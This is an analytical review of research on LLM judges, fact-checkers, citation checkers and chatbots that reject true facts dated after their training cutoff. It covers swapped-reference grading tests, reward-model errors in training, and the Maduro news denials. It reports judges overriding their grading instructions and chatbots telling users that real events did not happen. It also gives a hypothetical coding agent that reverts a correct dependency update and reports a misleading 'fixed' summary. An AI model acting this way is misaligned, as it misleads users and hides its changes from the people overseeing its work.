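One question is how many UC schools (University of California campuses) there are. The original reference is 10 and the random swap is 126. The table shows the four possible pairings and Qwen-3-30B's accuracy on each kind of pairing across the SciQ random swaps.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict that follows the reference | Qwen-3-30B's accuracy on SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
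| 10 | There are 10 | Correct | 99.9% |
| 10 | There are 126 | Incorrect | 97.4% |
| 126 | There are 10 | Incorrect | 83.9% |
| 126 | There are 126 | Correct | 14.7% |

The judge followed a consistent pattern, even though the last two figures average 49.3%, which looks like guessing. It marked answers roughly as if they had to be true and also agree with the reference. It rejected 85% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, and usually rejected the true answer for failing to match.

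If the new reference were a genuine update, such as Harrow 5.0, a judge that rejected a matching answer would be making a false rejection, and one that accepted the outdated answer would be making a false acceptance. GPT-4o mostly made false rejections, accepting only 14.0% of the answers that matched a swapped SciQ reference. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B accepted 92.7% of them, but it also accepted 76% of the original answers, which no longer matched the reference. Overall accuracy with swapped references was much closer, at 49.8% for GPT-4o and 58.3% for Qwen, so we can't tell from it which error a judge tends to make.

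### Why judges overrule the reference

Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges just had trouble with an unusual grading task. They found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. One question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference was "separationism", but GPT-4o answered "secularism". With swaps like this on NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared, so judges could follow a changed reference as long as it agreed with what they had learned.

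The researchers also replaced people's names with very famous or very obscure ones, chosen from the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views and the 50 with the fewest. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names.

Judge models probably have more information that counts against a reference when it names someone famous. A model has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to make it seem unlikely that he played the Elephant Man, as one swapped reference stated. It may have none about Jeong Ji-u, who was named in another as the father of the politician Ramkarpal Singh. If the same applies to genuine news, a judge should accept an unknown person as the new head of a company more readily than it would accept a film star, though nobody has tested this.

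### Fast-changing facts and true updates

The gap was small for the FreshQA questions labelled as fast-changing and larger for facts that never change. This is the opposite of what we would expect if outdated knowledge led judges to overrule references. Lee and colleagues suggest that models learn changing facts less firmly and so defer to the reference. A judge also has little reason to reject an unfamiliar share price when many nearby numbers could be right.

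Research based on DYNAMICQA found the reverse for passages, which were least persuasive about facts that tend to change. This research measured how far a passage shifts a model's own answer, while the other line of research measured verdicts on short answers. It is still unclear which pattern would apply to a judge that receives a surprising but true update.

No published test of judges seems to use only true references from after the judges' training cutoff. The closest evidence comes from the original FreshQA references, which date from August 2025, almost two years after GPT-4o's cutoff. GPT-4o's own answers disagreed with these references on 200 of the 452 questions, but as a judge it accepted about 97% of the candidate answers that matched them.

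That means GPT-4o rejected about 15 matching answers in total. Even if all 15 were among the 200 questions where it disagreed with the reference, it still accepted more than 92% of the matching answers to those questions, which is far better than its results with random swaps. But some of the 200 disagreements probably concern older facts that it had never learned, so the figure doesn't measure only how it treats post-cutoff facts.

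### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers tried several methods to make GPT-4o follow the reference. In the first, they warned it that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. In the second, they gave it worked examples with swapped references. In the third, they asked it to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and in the fourth, they took a majority vote over several such attempts. The table gives the remaining gap in points.

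| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The direct instruction helped but left a large gap. On SciQ, step-by-step reasoning made the results worse for random swaps and better for plausible ones. When the reference was absurd, reasoning let the judge generate the true answer and reject the reference. For example, one swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the enemy should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

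The researchers read the reasoning in 50 random-swap cases that GPT-4o got right with the standard prompt but wrong with step-by-step reasoning. In all 50, it overrode the reference with its own knowledge. However, the researchers had selected only failures, and on PopQA, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap even for random swaps.

Models trained to reason did much better than GPT-4o did when prompted to reason. The length of the reasoning may explain the difference, since the prompt limited GPT-4o to five bullet points. The training itself may also matter, but the experiment did not separate the two.

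Some developers already rely on such instructions. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that bases rewards on the verdicts of a Qwen2.5-7B judge, whose prompt forbids outside knowledge. With the standard prompt, the same judge model's score fell from 99.5% to 57.2% in Lee and colleagues' SciQ test with random swaps. Forbidding outside knowledge may reduce such errors, but GPT-4o's results give little reason to expect that it will eliminate them.

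A judge can be right to overrule the reference, because references contain mistakes too. The grading rules in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) allow a "World Knowledge Override", to be used sparingly. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a case in which Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted an answer that did not match the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference was about the actors in the 2003 film, while the answer was about the characters, which is a reasonable reading of the question. This was the only grading error in 30 answers that the researchers checked by hand.

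Letting a judge override the reference makes sense only if the judge is more reliable than the reference on that question. An outdated judge's stored knowledge cannot establish this. Overrides also make scores harder to compare, because two judges may reject different references. If developers correct a bad reference in the dataset instead, every judge receives the same correction.

### Why GPT-5's result may not conflict with GPT-5.2's

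Sun and colleagues also tested grading by having GPT-4o and human annotators mark 50 free-text answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between the humans and 0.79 on average between GPT-4o and a human. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4o's marks leaned towards what it had learned in training.

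One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home. The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, the reference answer was "Yes", and the candidate answer repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked the candidate answer incorrect because the methods were dangerous, which violated its grading instructions. But this is not a clear case of rejecting a reference, since GPT-4o faulted the added advice and not the "yes".

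Sun and colleagues warn that the problem may grow with stronger models, citing GPT-5.2's results on their reading tasks. GPT-5's gap of only 2.3 points as a judge seems to conflict with this, but judging differs from the reading tasks, and they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

In the reading task most relevant here, GPT-5.2 had to find an answer using only a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options. It did much worse when the passage was implausible. Lee and colleagues' judges only had to compare a short reference with a sentence that usually repeated it. That is closer to Sun and colleagues' copying task, in which contradictions made little difference.

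GPT-5.2's other poor result suggests the opposite. When told to ignore a plausible passage, it often followed the passage anyway, and a judge with that tendency would be more likely to follow a plausible reference. Its reading scores are therefore only weak evidence that it is a bad judge, though they don't show that it is a good one. Researchers could settle the question by running it through the swapped-reference test.

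High accuracy in ordinary grading does not show that a judge will follow a reference it disagrees with. GPT-4o scored 98.5% on SciQ before the swap and 49.8% after it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports 96.8% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 with its basic prompt, and the same swap test would be useful for newer judges like this one.

### Judges that answer the question first

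Developers often have no reference answers and ask a judge model to mark answers using its own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges this way on 21 tasks, including exam questions, mathematics and writing. A judge's ability to answer a question correctly was only weakly linked to how well it marked other models' answers to it. Most judges were too lenient, and their accuracy depended more on whether the answer being marked was correct than on whether they knew the answer themselves.

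The researchers then had each judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. The correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly rose by about 0.35 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, this method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly.

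Answering first can also make a judge much stricter. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject every correct answer to a question it gets wrong. A good model rarely gets arithmetic wrong, but if a fact changed after its training cutoff, it will nearly always give the old answer and so reject nearly every correct candidate. For example, a judge asked for the latest version of Harrow would answer "4.2" and mark "5.0" as wrong. Lin and colleagues warn about this kind of error, although they did not test post-cutoff facts.

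### How wrong verdicts affect training

In reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict can affect more than the answer being graded. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The models received 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and half a point for "I don't know". In the main experiments, the judges had no reference answers.

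One of the judges, Qwen3.5-9B, was set to accept only answers it rated almost certainly right. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but the judge rejected 11 of them. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capital questions outside its training set that it had answered correctly before. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

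The model could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had been refusing. They also took a copy of the same judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only the 12 verdicts, which confirmed that those verdicts mattered. The model refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

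The usual training statistics did not reveal the problem, because a model trained with equally strict but random rejections gave up about as many known answers overall. Adding more judges did not help much. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the trained models again refused to answer most questions in the category. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated grading, reports that nine leading judges make such similar mistakes that together they provide only about two independent votes.

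These judges rejected old facts because their settings were strict, but a judge that regularly rejected true answers about recent products could plausibly have the same effect. The trained model might then say "I don't know" when asked about new releases, even if it could have answered correctly. The experiment does not show that such training would make models deny that the releases exist, because its models learned to say "I don't know".

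It is also unclear how much a reference would have helped. When the researchers gave the Qwen judge the reference answers, the trained models kept all the former-state capitals. But the researchers tried this only at the judge's default setting, where the models kept the capitals even when the judge had no references. They also did not test references that contradicted the judge.

Replacing the judge with simple string matching creates other false rejections. On NQ-Open, string matching rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful check accepted. These errors were spread across all kinds of questions, and four of the six Qwen2.5-7B models trained this way ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. In mathematics, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that over 38% of the responses studied were correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, and that such errors slow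 training.

Some recent projects combine the two methods. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares the judge's verdict with a list of accepted answers and sends disagreements to a second judge, whose verdict is final. If both judges are out of date, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) checks for an exact match first and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge only when there is none. If the reference is "5.0", the answer "5.0" would pass without reaching the judge, but "version five" would still go to the judge.

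## Checking claims, citations and code newer than the model

A grader with a reference answer can compare a new answer against it, but a model reviewing a news claim, a manuscript or a code change usually has only the text and its own stored knowledge. The text is often new, because people check claims while they are in the news, cite recent papers and update their software to the latest release. The user has also asked the model to find faults.

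### How a request for faults turns "unfamiliar" into "wrong"

Suppose a colleague of the programmer writes a guide to upgrading to Harrow 5.0 and asks a chatbot to list the errors in it. The request implies that there are errors, and the version number looks like one because the latest version the chatbot knows of is 4.2. Having no record of version 5.0 is not an error in the guide, so to include the version number in the list, the chatbot has to say that version 5.0 does not exist. If he had asked for a translation instead, the chatbot might have kept the version number without comment, much as the models that Sun and colleagues tested copied implausible sentences without trouble.

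Models sometimes choose "wrong" even when they have a more cautious option. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested whether models could sort references into real, hallucinated and "potential", for references that need a human check. The 245 "potential" references in one test included variants of authors' names, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", and real papers with an added detail, such as a page range, that no database recorded. GPT-5.5 classified only 39 of them correctly and called 152 hallucinated. The researchers had made up the page ranges, so many of those verdicts were not false rejections. But no public record contradicted the details, so the model had treated missing evidence as evidence of fabrication.

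A request for a fact-check may also suggest that the claim is false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. The checkers had rated 76.3% of them false and only 4.3% true, with the rest unclear. A model trained on such material could start from the assumption that a claim it is asked to check is false. That assumption is reasonable for a viral rumour, but not for an upgrade guide whose author wants a routine check before sending it out.

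This explanation is partly conjecture. Lin and colleagues found that judges without reference answers were mostly too lenient, so evaluating something does not always make a model harsh. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking a model to summarise an accurate text written after its training cutoff, separately asking it to find errors in the same text, and comparing how often it denies the new facts.

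### Fact-checking before and after the cutoff

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, gave seven models about 6,000 claims from fact-checking websites and older datasets. The models could answer "true", "false" or "Unknown". To measure the effect of the training cutoff, the researchers compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025. These are the results for four of the models:

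| Model | F1, older claims | F1, newer claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", newer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 48.7% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 48.5% | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8% | 54.2% | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9% | 64.4% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

F1 measures correct classification and is averaged here so that true and false claims count equally. It fell for every model, and every model answered "Unknown" more often. The increase in "Unknown" answers is welcome, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 71% of the newer claims.

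The published scores do not separate true claims that a model rejected from false claims that it accepted. A second measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, helps a little. It is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when a model rejects true and false claims at the same rate. GPT-4o's coefficient fell from 0.405 to −0.022. The lower score means that it rejected both kinds of claim at about the same rate, but does not show how high that rate was. A model that rejected 80% of both kinds would score zero, and so would one that rejected 10% of both, although the first would reject eight times as many true claims.

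Some of the drop probably isn't due to the cutoff, since claims about recent events tend to be harder than the general knowledge questions in the older datasets. The models are also old now, and only their relative results are likely to be of much use for judging current ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the most recent of the seven, had the smallest drop.

Web search raised GPT-4o's F1 on the whole benchmark from 64.5% to 83.8%. However, Yang and colleagues retested with search only the claims that the model had got wrong. Search could therefore correct errors but not introduce new ones, so the real gain may be smaller.

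### A warning about misinformation that lowered belief in true claims

Guo and colleagues scored true and false claims separately. They compiled 40 true claims about events after October 2023, GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, and had GPT-4o write 240 false claims about the same events. They then had GPT-4o-mini role-play 50 different US adults and rate how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

Before rating the claims, the model received one of several briefings. One described persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to authority or fear, and asked the model to name any it found. A fuller version added that a persuasion strategy shows how somebody presents a claim, not whether the claim is false. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, counting only the false claims that the model reported having no factual basis to judge. The table shows average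 ratings. The Gemini figures for false claims are calculated from the published gaps between the ratings of true and false claims.

| Model and briefing | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no briefing | 4.03 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini, strategies with the added reminder | 4.69 | 2.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no briefing | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strategies only | 4.82 | 4.38 |

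Learning about the strategies made Gemini doubt true claims more, but not false ones. We would expect this if Gemini took the strategies themselves as signs of falsehood, because honest writers use them too. About 65% of the fact-checked claims in the researchers' collection appeal to authority, but so does a genuine release note that names the company behind it. With the reminder, Gemini's belief in true claims rose instead, and the gap between its belief in true and false claims widened from 0.88 to 1.96 points.

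The strategies alone widened GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.77 to 1.61 points, so they do not harm every model. A much milder briefing, which only asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of the model's knowledge, slightly lowered both models' belief in true claims but left GPT-4o-mini's gap unchanged.

The models gave ratings rather than verdicts, and a model playing a member of the public may answer differently from one working as a fact-checker. An average of 4.03 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, a reasonable response to an unfamiliar claim. The events happened after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, but possibly not after that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model. The experiment is better evidence of how a warning shifts a model's judgment than of how often models reject true news.

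The same researchers gave the briefings to 749 people, whose average belief in true claims stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 whichever briefing they received.

### Real references flagged as fabricated

Fabricated references often get past human reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* examines 100 of them in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GhostCite*, and 76.7% of the reviewers admitted that they did not check references thoroughly. Automated checking is therefore useful, and several conferences now rely on it.

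Some checkers ask a language model whether a reference is real, with or without search. Others extract the title and authors and look them up in databases of publications. Two studies compared general chatbots with specialised tools, including one from GPTZero, which is best known for detecting AI-written text. The table shows how many real references each checker labelled fake.

| Study | Checker | Real references called fake | Share |
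|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit* | GPT-5.2 | 1,379 of 2,889 | 48% |
| | GPTZero | 1,358 of 2,889 | 47% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 756 of 2,889 | 26% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 412 of 2,889 | 14% |
| | The researchers' own tool | 149 of 2,889 | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | GPTZero | 372 of 1,001 | 37% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 of 1,015 | 7% |
| | The researchers' own tool | 69 of 1,015 | 7% |
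| | GPT-5.5 | 50 of 1,015 | 5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 of 1,015 | 2% |

The newer chatbots did much better, but their test was also easier. Li and colleagues favoured references with complete entries in public databases, while Shi and colleagues took theirs from real manuscripts and preprints.

The first study's results also vary too much to treat them as fixed properties of the models. On another set, in which the researchers had made the fake references by altering real ones, GPT-5.2 called none of the 3,586 real references fake, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 called 94% of them fake. One possible reason is that the models did not always look anything up. When Shi and colleagues watched models in chat interfaces, they found that the models did not reliably search even when explicitly told to, and without a search a model has only its stored knowledge to use.

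These totals combine old and new references, so they don't show how many of the false rejections involved papers published after a model's cutoff.

### Why database lookups also fail

Tools that rely mainly on databases make the same error for different reasons. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 faulty. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker, which raised the fewest false alarms, missed 15 of the faulty references. RefChecker missed only one but flagged 36 sound references.

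The causes included errors in reading references from PDF files, incomplete database records and papers that the databases did not cover. New papers are especially likely to be missing because databases take time to add them. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, a 2026 proposal for checking student dissertations, therefore recommends checking a reference manually when a lookup fails, rather than rejecting it automatically.

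Results depend heavily on what counts as a flag. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built RefChecker and, in *Phantom References*, applied it to papers accepted at four conferences. They usually classed less than 1% of references as hallucinated, which would have been impossible if their procedure had wrongly flagged half of all sound references. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong. They ignored differences in year or venue and searched the web again for anything unresolved. Badalova and Mayr's test was much smaller and covered a wider range of faults, including wrong venues and identifiers.

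*AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports an even lower figure, with fewer than five legitimate sources wrongly flagged among 1,212 references. This is the developer's own count for a single procedure. Together with the strict RefChecker results, it suggests that a careful check can keep false alarms rare, though many available tools do not.

### A worked example with 60 references

Because fabricated references are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a manuscript has 60 references: 40 real papers from before the model's cutoff, 18 real papers from after it, and 2 fabricated ones. The model has no search and flags every reference it does not recognise. It recognises 90% of the older papers and none of the newer ones.

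| References | Number | Flagged from memory | Still flagged after a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, before the cutoff | 40 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Real, after the cutoff | 18 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 24 | 3.1 |

The model raises 24 flags, and only 2 of them (8%) are right. New papers account for 18 of the 22 false alarms. If all 58 real references had been older than the cutoff, the same model would have raised about 8 flags, and 2 would still be right.

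The last column shows the result of looking up the flagged references in a database that finds 95% of the real ones. About 3 flags remain, and 2 of them are right. The model is no better at recognising papers than before, but the lookup checks whether each paper exists instead of relying on the model's memory.

That improvement depends on how well the database covers new work. If it covered 95% of the older papers but only 70% of the newer ones, between 5 and 6 false alarms would remain alongside the 2 correct flags. The example also assumes that the model recognises neither fabricated reference. But a fabricated entry may combine a real title with the wrong authors, and a model that recognises the title could fail to flag it.

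Xu and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale. Their tool checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers and flagged 2,530, or about one in 870. The researchers examined the flagged citations by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid. The other 1,791 were less than 0.1% of all the citations, but they outnumbered the confirmed ones by more than two to one.

### Conferences that punish authors for false references

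The program chairs of ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology, rejected over 100 already accepted papers for citing work that did not exist. An automated system flagged suspicious citations, and senior organisers reviewed every one. Their statement does not give the number of flagged citations they cleared, which would have shown how often the system was wrong.

The EMNLP 2026 conference arranged for GPTZero's checker to examine every reference in every submission. According to GPTZero, senior organisers check the references it flags, but a paper with any unverifiable reference may be rejected without full review. All its authors may also be barred from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027.

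A reference that can't easily be verified may still be real, such as a workshop paper that no database has indexed. GPTZero's high false-alarm rates in the two comparisons make a human check essential, though the company may have improved its tool since then. Fortune (2026) reported that when GPTZero looked for fabricated references in NeurIPS 2025 papers, a staff member verified every flag by hand.

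A human check helps only if it uses independent evidence. An organiser who checks a flag by asking a chatbot without search may get the same wrong answer for the same reason. Opening the publisher's page takes longer but would settle most cases.

Li and colleagues warn that wrong verdicts can harm authors' reputations, and that even a real mistake in a reference does not prove misconduct. Authors who cite the newest work may have read the literature most carefully, but they are most at risk from a model's outdated training data because their reference lists contain the most entries missing from it.

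### Code that uses a newer version

Programs name the exact versions of the libraries they depend on, and programmers update those versions often. A model with a January 2026 cutoff will therefore often review code that refers to releases it has no record of. The model may also work as a coding agent, which can edit files and run commands as well as comment on code.

Suppose the programmer has moved her project to Harrow 5.0 and asks an agent to fix an unrelated bug. The agent might go wrong in stages:

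1. It reads the file that lists the project's dependencies, takes "5.0" for a typing error and changes it to "4.2".
2. It runs the program, which now fails because one of its functions exists only in 5.0.
3. It concludes that somebody invented the function and rewrites that part of the program in the older style.
4. It runs the tests again, and they pass.

The agent has replaced correct code with outdated but consistent code. The change looks sound because the tests pass, and a summary such as "fixed the dependency error" would make the mistake even harder to notice. If version 5.0 had fixed a security flaw, the agent's change would have brought it back.

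Names of language models carry the same risk. A program that uses GPT-6 Astra has to name the model, but Claude Opus 4.8 has no record of that name because its training cutoff came before Astra's release. If Claude replaced it with the name of an older model that is still available, the program would still run, and the owner might notice only that the answers had got worse or that the bill had changed.

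This sequence is an illustration, and it is uncertain how often coding agents behave this way. That frequency is harder to judge than the error rates of citation checkers. A proper test could ask a model to review real updates to library versions released after its cutoff, and count how often it denied that the new version existed or reversed the update. The test should also include updates to versions that do not exist, so that a model could not score well by accepting everything.

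Facts about code are usually easier to look up than facts about citations. Public package registries list the released versions of each library, and a single command can query them. The programmer's computer also has Harrow 5.0 installed, so the agent could read the version number there. However, public registries don't list a company's private packages, and a listed package isn't necessarily safe. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish harmful code under such a name. The lookup would then correctly show that the package exists, but the programmer still shouldn't install it.

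### What false alarms cost

Checking flags takes far more time than raising them. Xu and colleagues' 2,530 flags took 16 people about a month to check, or about eight flags per person per day if they did nothing else for 20 working days. A single author has fewer flags to check, but she may have to prove that a paper is real to someone who already believes it was made up.

Some writers will give in to the model because deleting a reference is quicker than defending it. A cautious writer may replace a real 2026 paper with an older one that the model recognises. The manuscript then gives less credit to recent researchers and describes an outdated state of the field. Writers may also replace a correct office-holder, price or version number with an old one because the model marked it as an error. Later readers will find the old fact and have no way of knowing that the first draft was right.

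False alarms also make real faults easier to miss. In the example with 60 references, an author who checks ten of the 24 flags at random has about a one in three chance of finding only genuine references. She could reasonably conclude that the model is useless for this task and ignore the other flags, leaving both fabricated references in her paper.

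## Breaking news, the decision to search and users' trust

People who ask a chatbot about the news usually just want to know what happened, unlike people who ask it to find errors in a text, which partly invites denials. Most chatbots can now look up the news, but they still sometimes deny real events, especially in the first hours. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine WIRED asked four chatbots about it that morning, and two replied that it had not happened.

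### Four answers to the same question

A little before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free default versions because most people use those. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises "real-time answers to any question". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces long extracts from the denials by ChatGPT and Perplexity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom WIRED had asked for comment, notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

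| Chatbot | Reply |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Denied both the invasion and the capture, and stated that Maduro was still in power |
| Perplexity | Denied that an invasion had led to Maduro's capture, and suggested that the user had seen misinformation |
| Claude | Replied that it had no record of such an event, then searched the web and described it |
| Gemini | Answered correctly |

ChatGPT and Perplexity both denied the true information and explained it away. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines, social media misinformation and reports of sanctions or criminal charges that people had mistaken for military action. Perplexity's reply suggested that any such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

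ChatGPT and Perplexity denied both the invasion and the capture. Nobody disputed the capture, but a chatbot could reasonably have questioned the word "invaded". Slashdot's readers argued about whether a raid to seize one man counts as an invasion.

Claude had no record of the capture either, but it said so and then looked for news. An old training cutoff explains why a model does not know about an event, but Claude's reply shows that the model does not have to deny that the event happened.

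This was one question asked on one morning, so it is weak evidence of which product is most reliable. Several Slashdot readers reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all answered correctly that afternoon.

### How a chatbot decides whether to search

Searching the web takes time and costs money, so most chatbots do not do it for every question. In some products, the model decides whether to use its search tool. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, describes automated routing systems that decide whether to search based on signals in the question and its context. The companies do not disclose how these systems work.

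The decision to search can become circular. If a model's stored knowledge has Maduro in power, a question about his capture appears to have a false premise. The model can apparently correct that premise from memory, so it has no reason to search. But without a search, it never finds the reports that would show its memory is out of date.

A model can wrongly decide not to search if it ignores what the user's question implies. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that one wrong denial does as much harm as 200 unnecessary searches. Searching is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the event happened is above 1 in 200. A model that relies only on its stored knowledge might put the chance that a sitting president was captured at 1 in 10,000 and skip the search. But people rarely ask why something happened unless they have heard that it did. A model that took this into account might put the chance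 at 1 in 5 and search.

The first model's estimate gets lower as the news gets stranger, so the model is least likely to search for the events it is least able to predict from its stored knowledge.

Perplexity explained its error differently. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it, which could lead to an answer from old data. A filter like this can cause a false rejection even if the model would have accepted the news after a normal search. If the claim's strangeness triggered the filter, the problem would again be circular, but Perplexity has not explained what triggered it.

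In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how often five commercial models search when they need to. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training cutoffs as far as they knew, and 200 general questions with well-known answers. One news question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included "Not enough information" as a possible answer.

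GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only two of the 200 general ones. With search, both answered 83% of the news questions correctly, compared with 37% and 24% without it. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It chose "Not enough information" for 90 of the 152 questions on which it did not search. In those 90 cases, the model indicated that it lacked the answer but still did not search, which is a different failure from overconfidence.

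The wording of a question also affected whether the models searched. About 58% of the news questions contained an explicit time reference, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1. They added a point when the model searched and answered correctly, usually subtracted one when it did not search, and divided the total by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time reference and 0.57 to 0.58 on the others.

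WIRED's question about Maduro had no date or word such as "latest". That may have made a search less likely, though ChatGPT did search when the Tow Center later used the same wording.

The evidence for a difference between models is weaker than the evidence for the effect of wording. The researchers discovered afterwards that Mistral Small had received their instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini had not. They ran each question once and did not check their method of detecting searches against the raw output. They gave the models no way to answer that the event had not happened, so the study measures missed searches, not denials.

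A missed search is even more likely to go unnoticed when the news comes up in passing. In April 2026, the writer Abe Gurko was using ChatGPT to edit an essay that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City since 1 January. ChatGPT interrupted to say that the mayor was Eric Adams. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite that reprints Gurko's account, describes a similar argument over Maduro during a conversation about US foreign policy. Neither user had asked a question about the news, so a system that looks for such questions would probably not have searched.

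Searching every time would not fully solve the problem. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at abstaining on questions that don't, including those with false premises.

### Expected behaviour or a defect

WIRED called the denials "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, 16 months before the raid. WIRED advised readers to remember that chatbots' knowledge is likely to be out of date.

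The Tow Center disagreed, arguing that if the cutoff were the real limit, ChatGPT would give outdated answers every time. But when its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It called the failure "a product defect" because the companies advertise live search as the way their products stay current.

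Other changes over the two days could explain the better answer without any inconsistency in how ChatGPT handles identical questions. OpenAI may have already patched the problem, as Marcus guessed after getting a correct answer within a couple of hours. By 5 January, a search system also had far more coverage to find.

However, a test by the Indian news outlet Republic World on the same day favours the Tow Center's explanation. *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes asking four chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but treated the reports as speculation and rejected the premise.

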